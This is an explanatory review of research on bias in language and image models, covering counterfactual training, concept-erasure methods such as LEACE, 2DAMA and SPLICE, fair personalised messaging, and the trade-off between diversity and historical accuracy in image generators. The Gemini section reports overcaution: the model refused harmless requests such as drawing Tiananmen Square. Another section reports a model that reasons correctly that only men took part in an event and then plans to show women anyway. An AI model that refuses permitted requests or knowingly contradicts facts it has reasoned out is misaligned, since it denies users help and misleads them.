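A separate trial on 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education is more encouraging. By GPT-4's ratings, the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, while refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. These questions are closer to what people really ask, though the judge is a model, and an old one now.

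### Training for equal treatment only where it belongs

Most requests to an assistant aren't multiple-choice questions about groups. A user might mention that she is a woman while asking for help with a budget, and she should get as good an answer as a man would. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 counterfactual pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct answer, and trained a model to respond alike only to pairs where the difference should not matter.

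One study found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that a second "reward" model scores highly, improves answers overall but widens the gap in quality between groups. The usual procedure compares only answers to the same prompt, so it never compares the answers a man gets with those a woman gets. Reward models can also be biased. The one in this study gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

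Demir and colleagues therefore compare the answers under a single prompt. Suppose a man and a woman ask the same question about a medical follow-up. A program rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman, changing only words such as "he" and "male". The reward model then scores both sets of answers as replies to the woman's prompt, so any bias it has about that prompt affects both equally. The program repeats the comparison the other way round, and training brings the average scores closer together. Unlike methods that penalise every changed word, this one still lets the wording differ freely.

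The paper reports smaller differences between groups with no loss of quality, and says the models still adapt their answers where group membership matters. But two sets of answers can have the same average score and still differ in important ways. If women got warm, vague advice and men got blunt, detailed advice, a reward model might rate both equally.

### What a designer can do

For factual questions, the most direct step is to give the model the facts. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents or statistics and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval should help when the model lacks the figure, but a model instructed to be unbiased may still discard a correct answer. For factual questions, it would be safer to replace that instruction with one to report what the retrieved source shows, along with the source's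 date and scope.

For questions that depend on a value, a specific rule is likely to work better than a general appeal to fairness. Wang and colleagues mention one such rule, that affirmative action applies only to occupations in which a marginalised group is already underrepresented. A model with labour statistics in its prompt could check that condition, whereas an instruction to "be equitable" doesn't specify when affirmative action applies.

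Giving the model solved examples is another option that takes little effort. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one example of each kind raised GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on cultural appropriation from 68% to 80%, while the two-step method lowered it to about 61%. The examples did not help every model; Llama-3-8B's DiffAware score, for example, stayed almost at zero on the same set. The examples also came from the same set as the test questions, so they showed the models much of what the answers would look like. A designer with a narrow task can legitimately use examples from that task in the same way.

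An advantage of a separate labelling step, whatever its accuracy, is that a designer can inspect it. If the step labels 97% of requests "difference", something is wrong, and the designer can see that in the log before any user complains. If the system also gives reasons, DART's results are a good reason to check those as well as the decisions.

### How far to trust the scores

A model's answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on how the questions are formatted. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats. The choices might have letters, numbers or bullet points, and the model might state its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and question set, format accounted for 90% of the variation between runs in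 DiffAware and 85% in CtxtAware.

Those percentages compare the effect of format with random variation between repeated runs, so they don't measure how large the swings were. But in the sets on offensive remarks and affirmative action, Tang and colleagues found that changing the format routinely moved models through the whole range of ranks. A small lead on this benchmark in a single format is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

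The benchmark's 16,000 questions also include many rewordings of the same situations. The 1,000 legal questions that call for a distinction come from 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times. In the set on offensive remarks, the questions that call for a distinction mostly contain crude jokes, while the others come from a different collection and contain harmless sentences, such as a line from an actor's biography. A model could score well on CtxtAware there just by noticing the difference in style.

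Four of the eight sets explicitly concern the United States, and Wang and colleagues say the others probably reflect Western values too. A system for Indian or Brazilian users would need different laws and statistics, and different answers to some of the normative questions. The benchmark also omits medical reasons for treating groups differently, which many real systems will need to consider.

A designer can fill such gaps with pairs of questions written for the task. A clinic's assistant should mention cervical screening when a woman asks which routine checks she is due, but not when a man who has never had a cervix asks the same thing. If both ask how to change an appointment, they should get equally useful answers. It helps to put each question in several formats and count both the times the model misses a relevant difference and the times it adds an irrelevant one. It also helps to read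 the free-text replies, because multiple-choice answers don't show differences in tone or detail.

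## Training and editing models to drop stereotypes and keep facts

An instruction applies to a whole answer, but developers can also try to change how a model handles single words. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the goal with two prompts. A model should assign about equal probability to "he" and "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", since the sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender, but it should strongly favour "he" after "The king laughed because".

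Each layer of a language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities of the next word. Training rewards gender facts and gender stereotypes alike, so the same numbers can encode both.

Removing gender from a model's representations altogether would be a crude remedy, because the model needs that information for the king prompt. It can also need it for the salesperson prompt. If the sentence before that prompt were "My sister sells cars", a model without gender in its representations could no longer tell that "she" is right.

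### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing one concept from a representation. Let *x* be the representation of a word, shifted so that its average over all words is zero, and let *z* be the concept, for example 1 for male and −1 for female. LEACE finds the matrix *P* that

minimises E‖*Px* − *x*‖² subject to Cov(*Px*, *z*) = 0

The first part is the average squared change to the representation. The second part requires each number in the new representation to have zero covariance with the concept, so the number no longer tends to rise or fall with the concept. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a cut-off, then cannot learn to predict the concept from the representation.

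In this invented example, two numbers represent each word. The second shows rank, and the first mixes rank with gender.

| Word | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| boy | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| queen | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| girl | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The male words average 2 on the first number and the female words average −2. Setting the first number to zero for every word would remove gender, with an average squared change of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. LEACE keeps the part of the first number that reflects rank, so it changes each word by 2, for an average squared change of only 4. But "king" and "queen" are now identical, so a model can't use these numbers to identify a king as a man.

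The general solution is *P* = *I* − *W*⁺Π*W*. The matrix *W* "whitens" the numbers by rescaling and mixing them so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Π picks out the directions that vary with the concept, *W*⁺ undoes the whitening, and the subtraction removes those directions from the original numbers.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a more complex network may still detect the concept. It also holds only for all the words taken together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter requirement, that the concept be undetectable within each category of the task. Suppose a number is high for male surgeons and female nurses, and low for female surgeons and male nurses. Its overall covariance with gender can be zero, but anyone who knows a person's job can still infer their gender from the number.

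### Erasing the stereotype and sparing the fact

A developer who wants a model to keep treating "king" as male can use LEACE to erase a stereotype score instead of gender itself. In an earlier project, annotators rated English occupation words separately for gender stereotype and for gender by definition. "Plumber" is strongly male by stereotype, while "waitress" is female by definition.

The stereotype and factual scores overlap, so erasing one damages the other. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers, *a* and *b*, represent each word, both with a variance of 1. The stereotype score is *a*, and the factual score is 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. LEACE removes *a* and leaves 0.8*b* of the factual score, which is 64% of its variance.

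Limisiewicz and colleagues designed their method, 2DAMA, to limit this loss. They start from a theorem that LEACE leaves the factual signal's covariance intact under two conditions. The first is that once the representation is known, the stereotype signal gives no further information about the factual signal (conditional independence). The second is that the two signals vary along perpendicular directions. The example above doesn't meet the second condition, because its directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), meet at about 53 degrees.

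The paper calls conditional independence "strong and unlikely to hold" in a real model. For example, "waitress" both states a gender and names a job that people associate with women, and the line between the two kinds of cue often depends on context. The second condition also needs correcting. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the directions must be at right angles after whitening. The 2DAMA proof treats whitening as a rotation, which would preserve right angles, but whitening also stretches the data, which can change the angles.

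In practice, 2DAMA replaces the theorem's conditions with a threshold, *t*. It splits the part of the representation that varies with either signal into separate dimensions, compares how strongly each one varies with the two signals, and uses *t* to decide whether to keep or erase it.

Both the January 2025 preprint and the version published that October describe this rule as erasing the dimensions that vary *t* times more with the factual signal than with the stereotype. That would erase the facts, so the sentence must have the two signals reversed. According to a figure caption in the paper, 2DAMA keeps a dimension if its stereotype covariance is below the threshold. The interpretation that best fits the results is that 2DAMA keeps a dimension if its stereotype signal is less than *t* times its factual signal. At the usual setting of 0.05, the factual signal must be more than 20 times as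 strong as the stereotype signal for the dimension to be kept.

### How the edit changes the weights

2DAMA builds on the same team's earlier method, DAMA, which edits feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that transform each token's representation separately. The researchers insert 219 occupations into 11 templates, such as "The … laughed because", and record the numbers that enter each chosen layer. They then search for the layer output that would make a gendered pronoun most likely. The edit changes the layer's weights so that its output no longer varies with this gendered signal. The researchers use another 286 prompts, with words such as "king" and "queen", to identify the factual signal that the edit should preserve.

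The original DAMA required a developer to decide in advance how many dimensions to erase, but using LEACE for the erasure makes this unnecessary. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that LEACE erases at most one direction for a concept with only two values. The gendered signal in this edit is a long list of numbers, so LEACE can erase hundreds of directions.

The researchers edited 12 layers of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. In each layer, 2DAMA erased between 304 and 782 dimensions and kept between 12 and 22. This removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype signal, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. A few dimensions carry a strong factual signal and relatively little of the stereotype signal, which is spread thinly over many dimensions. But more than half of the factual signal lies in dimensions that carry too much of the stereotype signal to meet the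 threshold for being kept. That share is the best available measure of how entangled the two signals are, at least in this model.

### What happened to the pronouns

To test the edited models, the researchers used occupations that had played no part in the editing. They subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" after each prompt and fitted the equation

*y* = *a*ₛ*x*ₛ + *a*f*x*f + *b*

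Here *y* is the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she", *x*ₛ is the word's stereotype score and *x*f is its factual score. Both scores run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). If *a*ₛ is 0.244, *y* is 24.4 percentage points higher for a word that is fully male by stereotype than for a neutral word with the same factual score.

The last column of the table comes from WinoBias, a test of whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", the model has to connect "she" with the mechanic. The gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against one. "Plain erasure" means DAMA with LEACE but without the step that preserves the facts.

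| Model | Stereotype effect, *a*ₛ | Factual effect, *a*f | WinoBias gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 0.234 | 0.311 | 33.6 |
| Plain erasure | 0.118 | 0.171 | 22.9 |
| 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, unedited | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 |
| Plain erasure | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 |
| Plain erasure | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 |
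| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 |

On Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA cut the stereotype effect by 51% and the factual effect by 36%. Plain erasure cut them by 60% and 51%. The sparing step therefore helped keep factual gender information, but the abstract's word "preserving" is too strong, because the method still lost over a third of the factual effect. The general lean towards "he" (*b* in the equation) fell from 0.097 to 0.023.

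Results on the other two models give less reason to prefer 2DAMA. On Llama 2 7B, it kept slightly more of both the factual and stereotypical effects than plain erasure did, in almost the same proportion. On Llama 3 8B, it kept 0.052 more of the factual effect but also 0.056 more of the stereotypical one. A developer could get a similar result by erasing less.

The WinoBias gap shrank in all three models but stayed large. On Llama 2 13B, accuracy was still 27 points lower when the stated gender went against a stereotype. This test is closer to summarizing than the pronoun prompts are, because the sentence states the person's gender and the model only has to use that information.

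2DAMA slightly reduced the models' general ability. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on two sets of science questions fell from 72.6% to 71.2% and from 46.8% to 46.1%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.68 to 19.90. The smaller Llama 2 model's perplexity rose more, from 21.28 to 23.66, and Llama 3 8B lost 3.6 points on one of the question sets. The researchers suspect they edited too many of Llama 3's layers. All three models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones might respond differently.

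### Stereotypes in translation

Translation makes the loss of factual gender more visible, because many languages mark gender on articles, verbs or job titles. A German translation of "The salesperson is not working today", for example, has to begin with *Der* or *Die*. Limisiewicz and colleagues used such prompts in German and Czech to edit ALMA-R 13B, a translation model built on Llama 2.

They tested it on WinoMT, a set of English sentences whose pronouns show a person's gender. The scores below are based on how often the translation gives the job title the correct gender. The stereotype gap is the difference in score between people whose jobs fit gender stereotypes and people whose jobs don't. The male–female gap is positive when the system does better for men.

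| System | German: stereotype gap | German: male–female gap | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Plain erasure | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Every edit reduced the stereotype gap, but in Czech every edit also widened the male–female gap in men's favour, from 2.1 points to between 7.2 and 17.7. A higher threshold, which preserves more of the factual signal, limited this widening. The German score of −10.1 is a gap of about ten points in women's favour, a larger imbalance than the original 3.7. The paper treats it as an improvement because it marks lower numbers as better.

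On a second test, made of naturally occurring sentences, 2DAMA at the lower threshold cut the stereotype gap from 7.8 to 4.4 in German and from 11.7 to 4.5 in Czech. The male–female gap fell from 32.5 to 27.8 in German but rose from 9.2 to 11.0 in Czech. Translation quality on COMET, an automatic measure, dropped by 1.6 points from English into German and by 1.2 from English into Czech, but hardly changed from either language into English. The drop may overstate the loss in quality, because a system that favours men has an advantage if the test set mentions more men than women.

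Editing with prompts in one language also affected other languages. Editing with German prompts cut the Czech stereotype gap from 26.3 to 15.1, more than Czech prompts did, and the Russian gap from 10.2 to 4.0. It also raised the male–female gap in Czech from 2.1 to 21.6. This fits earlier evidence that some stereotypes carry over between languages. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different German stereotype gaps, 22.6 and 14.4, for what looks like the same edited system.

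Ordinary training is another option. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested translation from languages that don't mark gender and found that GPT-4 and Google Translate used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones when the text concerned leadership or professional success. Training an open translation model, mBART-50, on the study's own examples largely removed the bias. Limisiewicz and colleagues object that training on non-stereotypical sentences makes a model more specialised and worse at unrelated tasks. That is a serious drawback for a general assistant, but a minor one for a system that only translates.

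### Making the surviving facts easier to read

LEACE requires the changed representation to have no covariance with the stereotype. SPLICE, by Holstege and colleagues, also requires the representation's covariance with the factual score to stay exactly as it was.

In the earlier two-number example, LEACE turns (*a*, *b*) into (0, *b*), while SPLICE turns it into (0.75*b*, *b*). Suppose the next part of the model computes factual gender as 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The result is 0.8*b* after LEACE and 1.25*b* after SPLICE. SPLICE amplifies what is left so that the rest of the model, which hasn't changed, still receives a signal of the original strength, but it can't recover the information that was in *a*. It also makes a larger average squared change, 1.56 instead of 1.

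A theorem in the paper shows that if a developer retrains the model's last layer after the erasure, without the usual penalty on large weights, LEACE and SPLICE lead to identical predictions. Both methods keep the same information, and the retrained layer can amplify it without SPLICE's help. SPLICE is useful when retraining is impractical, as it usually is for a large language model.

The researchers applied SPLICE to the last layer's representations in three Llama models and measured how the stereotype and factual scores affected the odds of "he" against "she". In Llama 2 13B, each extra unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.84 before the change and by 0.81 afterwards. Each extra unit of factual score multiplied them by 20.2 before and 33.2 afterwards. With LEACE instead, the multipliers were 0.88 for the stereotype score and 16.3 for the factual score. SPLICE therefore removed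 the stereotype's effect, even reversing it slightly, and made this model more sensitive to facts.

On Llama 3 8B, the factual figure fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE and to 7.7 with LEACE, so SPLICE reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Its results are odds, while those for 2DAMA are differences in probability, so the two methods can't be ranked from these numbers.

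### Training on rewrites that pass several tests

Personalised text poses a harder problem, because the output is supposed to depend on the reader's group. A health agency might want one vaccination message for young men and another for older women, without being more forceful or less formal with either. In *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, Islam (2026) treats this as a problem with several goals:

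minimise (*F*₁, …, *F*ₖ) subject to *P* ≥ τ

Each *F* measures one difference between groups, such as a gap in formality, and *P* measures how well the messages suit their intended readers. Without the constraint, a model could remove every difference by sending everyone the same message.

No single training formula covers all these goals, so the method selects examples. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes messages for readers who differ only in gender or age group. A larger model from the same family rewrites them, sometimes two at a time to match their tone. For the final training runs, each reader profile has up to five candidate messages: the original and the versions from four earlier runs.

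Each candidate must then pass a series of checks. It must be a reasonable length, narrow the gap in persuasive style by a set amount, and score above a minimum for personalisation. It also must not be much less personalised than the original or widen the gaps in emotion, word choice or formality by much.

The program keeps the passing candidates that are on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other candidate equals or beats on every measure. Suppose candidate A cuts the persuasion gap by 30% and the formality gap by 10%, B cuts both by 20%, and C cuts them by 15% and 5%. The program drops C because A and B each beat it on both measures, and keeps A and B because each beats the other on one. It then picks the one with the higher weighted score, using personalisation to break ties. The small model trains on the winner. If the lowest-scoring candidate that passed the gates scores far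 enough below the winner, the model also trains on the pair, learning to prefer the better message.

Islam tested the method on 240 climate messages and 200 vaccination messages. The table compares the original model with two of the trained versions, one trained on paired rewrites that had to do well on several measures and the other on the preference pairs. The numbers are gaps between messages for men and for women, so lower is better.

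| Model | Climate: persuasion | Climate: formality | Vaccination: persuasion | Vaccination: formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.833 | 0.071 | 0.844 | 0.035 |
| Paired rewrites | 0.877 | 0.039 | 0.747 | 0.007 |
| Preference pairs | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.927 | 0.045 |

Preference training did well on climate but badly on vaccination, where it left six of the ten measures worse than in the original model. With paired rewrites, the persuasion gap moved in opposite directions on the two subjects. Personalisation stayed above 0.94 in all these cases, compared with about 0.95 to 0.96 in the original model. A simpler version, which rewrote each message separately, lowered personalisation to 0.925 on climate and 0.913 on vaccination. Results also changed when Islam trained a Gemma model instead.

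Some of these reversals may be noise, since the study generated only one message for each combination of reader and theme. The gates apply to the training examples, so they can't guarantee that the trained model will meet the same limits. Islam sensibly recommends choosing a model separately for each use, with several measures and a limit on how much any of them may worsen, which means there is no general recipe yet.

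The method also can't distinguish justified differences from stereotypes. A vaccination message for pregnant women should contain advice that a message for men doesn't need. But a message that tells women to think of their families might also score well for personalisation, because it sounds meant for women. Requiring a minimum level of personalisation could therefore preserve the stereotype along with the useful advice.

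### Mostly he and she

The tests of 2DAMA and SPLICE on language models all treat gender as either male or female. The 2DAMA prompts list "they" as a possible continuation, but the scores compare only "he" and "she". Islam's method covers age as well as gender. None of these studies tries to separate facts about race or culture from stereotypes about them. The counterfactual training of Demir and colleagues does cover race, but it evens out the quality of answers rather than separating facts from stereotypes.

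The mathematics also works for more than two groups. Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE to remove information about which of three languages a comment was in while keeping information about whether it was toxic. But suitable examples are harder to find for race than for gender. English has pairs such as "king" and "queen", which differ in little besides gender, and the next pronoun a model produces shows which gender it has inferred. Few such word pairs exist for race, pronouns don't indicate it, and names only hint at it.

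A list of gender stereotypes made in one country may not suit another. An earlier version of *Dual Debiasing* points out that women made up more than 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 2021, but 36% in the United States. In many Slavic and Baltic languages, the word for "doctor" is less strongly associated with men than in English, or is even associated more with women. A developer who uses ratings of English words to edit a model for Lithuanian could therefore correct a bias the model doesn't have and miss its actual bias.

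## Diversity and historical accuracy in generated images

Pictures of people nearly always suggest race and gender, so developers of image generators have to decide what people look like when the user hasn't specified. Google's approach to this failed publicly in February 2024.

Google's chatbot Gemini had been generating images of people with the Imagen 2 model for about three weeks when users began sharing historically inaccurate ones. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* describes images that showed a Black woman as a US founding father, and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. AP could not verify which prompts had produced them. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

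The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. When AP tried Gemini that day, the model would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Raghavan didn't say what the tuning consisted of, so outsiders can't tell whether Google had changed the model's weights, added hidden text to prompts or both.

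Meta's image generator, Imagine, had the same problem as Google's. The Decoder reported an Axios test in which Imagine drew people of colour as founding fathers in response to a generic prompt such as "founding fathers".

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people later in 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It gives no test results and doesn't explain how Gemini now recognises prompts that shouldn't produce a range of people. The US executive order on federal purchases of AI later used failures of this kind as its first example.

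### How a diversity instruction works

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a system in which a language model in ChatGPT expands the user's short request into a detailed description, and DALL·E 3 generates an image from that description. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when a request didn't specify their identity.

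In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3, which expands a prompt into a longer description before generating an image. The prompt "a group of rich people" became a description that began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked only for "rich people", the description didn't mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it. They also asked 20 times for "a successful person". The expanded descriptions didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, but every picture showed a young man who appeared to be white, so the image model must have added those details itself.

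Rewriting prompts has side effects. OpenAI reports that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. In another case, the prompt asked for a woman playing the violin next to an Asian man with a guitar, and the word "Asian" also changed the violinist's appearance. Having a second model revise the description raised the score on OpenAI's internal test from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without this step, partly because it would have slowed the system down.

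A more basic problem is that a simple rule can't distinguish the prompt "a doctor" from "the Founding Fathers". Neither contains a word for race or gender, so a rule that adds "diverse" whenever such words are missing will change both. If the designer removes the rule, the system depicts the Founding Fathers accurately but goes back to showing doctors as mostly white men. The mathematical limit on accuracy and evenness doesn't force this choice, because it applies only within a single question. To treat the two prompts differently, the system needs a historical fact that neither prompt contains.

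A fixed instruction also works poorly for pictures of one person, because variety can exist only across many pictures and the system handles each request separately. The instruction may just replace one default person with another. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a small test of ChatGPT in April 2026. Without special instructions, ChatGPT drew white people for nine of 11 jobs. When told to avoid stereotypes, it drew nearly the same person for most of the jobs, a woman with short dark hair and racially ambiguous features. The test produced only 22 pictures, one for each job and condition, so it is an example of the problem and not a measurement of it. A program could avoid the problem by choosing each person's attributes at random and writing them into the prompt, much as Che and colleagues did with characters in stories.

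### Measuring the cost to historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, were the first to systematically measure how diversity instructions affect the historical accuracy of generated images. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of participants, and lists which races or genders took part and which was most common. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the participants using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

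The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the participants, first with a plain prompt and then with each of two diversity instructions. In one, they asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". In the other, they said that anyone could have the role irrespective of gender, skin colour or race. The program FairFace then detected the faces in each picture and classified each face by gender, using two categories, and by race, using seven.

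The main accuracy score is the share of the seven groups whose presence or absence in the picture matches the historical record. If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces, five of the seven groups match, for a score of 71%. A picture showing only Black people would also score 71%, so the measure doesn't distinguish a picture with a few wrongly added faces from one in which every face is wrong.

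The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. The last two columns convert the published percentages into numbers of groups.

| Prompt | Accuracy on groups present | Groups wrong, out of seven | Excess groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| With the "irrespective" instruction | 56.4% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Instruction plus facts from a language model's memory | 60.9% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
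| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The instruction clearly made the pictures less accurate, but most of the measured error was present without it. Stable Diffusion's accuracy started at a similar level and fell less, to 60.8% with this instruction and 58.6% with the other.

Wan and colleagues give more dramatic figures in their abstract, where they report that the instructions increased divergence from the true level of diversity by 181.66% and reduced accuracy by 11.03%. These are relative changes, and the first is the average of four results for DALL·E 3. Under the two instructions, divergence rose by about 50% and 63% for race, but by more than 300% both times for gender, because the plain prompts had already produced results close to the truth on gender. The 11.03% matches the fall in gender accuracy under one instruction, from 78.4% to 69.7%, whereas the average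 of all four falls is 11.4%. One row of the gender results is identical for both image models on all four measures, probably because of a copying error, so the race results are safer to rely on.

### Looking up who took part

Asking a language model to think step by step before writing the image prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy on race, but it sometimes failed. Wan and colleagues found that the model could correctly conclude that only men had taken part in an event, then follow the diversity instruction and plan how to include women anyway.

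One remedy is to put the facts into the image prompt. A program searches Wikipedia for passages about who took part in the historical event. A language model works out from these which groups were present and adds this to DALL·E 3's prompt alongside a diversity instruction. This raised accuracy on race to 69.5% with one instruction and 68.6% with the other, both above the 64.9% for the plain prompt. A simpler version skips the search and relies on what the language model already knows. It was less accurate on race than the version with retrieval, but slightly more accurate on gender with one of the instructions.

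The comparison favours retrieval because the researchers used the same search procedure to build the answer key. A system that finds the same passages will tend to match the key, even where the passages are wrong. Retrieval would also help less with events that Wikipedia covers badly. Because every DoFaiR prompt is historical, the benchmark doesn't test whether a system that looks up facts still produces diverse images for non-historical prompts, such as a request for pictures of doctors.

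### What a face classifier can get wrong

FairFace classifies race from appearance. The people in generated images have no ancestry or self-description to check against, so software can at most estimate how viewers are likely to perceive their race. Those estimates are often wrong; Huang and colleagues found that about 20% of the race labels in their own study of image generators were incorrect.

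Errors of that size matter more in group pictures. Suppose a picture correctly shows five white men, and the classifier mislabels one face in five at random. It would label all five correctly only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so about two times in three it would detect at least one group that isn't there. Some of the excess groups that DoFaiR found with plain prompts may therefore be classifier errors. Comparisons between prompts are more trustworthy than the scores, since the same classifier labeled every picture. However, it may make more mistakes on some groups than on others.

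### Hidden instructions in newer image models

Many newer image generators use a language model, with its own system prompt, to interpret the user's prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight generators, four of which had such a language model. They made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, which ranged from "A botanist" to long descriptions. A model that can read images then classified the people shown by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score is 0 if the people are spread evenly over the categories and rises towards 1 as they become more alike. It excludes any attribute that the prompt specifies.

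Among eight generators, those with a language model followed prompts more closely but had higher bias scores. The generators also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference. Specifying one attribute in a prompt could also make others less varied. The prompt "A female civil engineer", for instance, often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

Changing only the system prompt is a more direct test. The table shows the bias scores for prompts that name only an occupation.

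| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Park and colleagues show that system prompts add gender associations before image generation begins, but removing the default system prompt lowered the bias scores by only 0.014 and 0.010, so most of the bias evidently comes from elsewhere. The fixed fairness instruction made both models slightly worse.

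FairPro, the researchers' remedy, writes a new system prompt for each request. The language model inside the generator receives the user's prompt and a request to identify stereotypes that the picture might contain. It then writes instructions that keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. For "a male art teacher", the gender stays fixed while ethnicity and age can change. FairPro adds about 5% to the running time of Qwen-Image and 23% to that of SANA1.5. It reduced bias more than any simpler method the researchers tried, but 0.746 is still far from an even spread. The reduction was smallest for age.

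The bias score uses equal shares as its standard, and the study didn't include historical prompts. "The Founding Fathers" doesn't specify race or gender, so a language model that took the rule about unspecified attributes literally could repeat Gemini's mistake. A sensible but apparently untested approach would be to look up the facts first, as Wan and colleagues did, and let FairPro vary only what the facts leave open.

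### What the leading systems do

OpenAI began publishing separate scores for variety and historical accuracy when it added an image generator to GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often a set of 20 pictures from one open prompt, such as "a doctor", includes people of more than one race. A second test uses prompts with an expected answer, such as "The founding fathers", and counts how often the people shown match that answer.

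| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Match with expected identity | 92% | 97% |

Variety and accuracy improved together. DALL·E 3's 92% is hard to compare with its much worse DoFaiR score because OpenAI used only prompts for which it expected no variation, while DoFaiR includes events with mixed participants. OpenAI's second test also includes the prompt "A stereotypical Indian person", so a model can score higher partly by drawing a stereotype when the user asks for one. OpenAI expects the system to comply if a user explicitly asks for an ahistorical founding father.

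OpenAI's newer documents don't continue these measurements. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes a "thinking" mode that can search the web while it makes a picture. A model with this mode could look up who attended an event before drawing it, as Wan and colleagues recommend. But neither this card nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a test of demographic variety or historical accuracy.

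Outside researchers have found strong defaults in other recent models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, known as Nano Banana, using neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Software classified 96.4% of the people as white. About 94% of the people in Nano Banana's images were women, while 71% of those in GPT Image 1.5's were men. GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 73% of the time for "someone". Balestri used the companies' developer interfaces, so a consumer app that rewrites prompts could behave differently.

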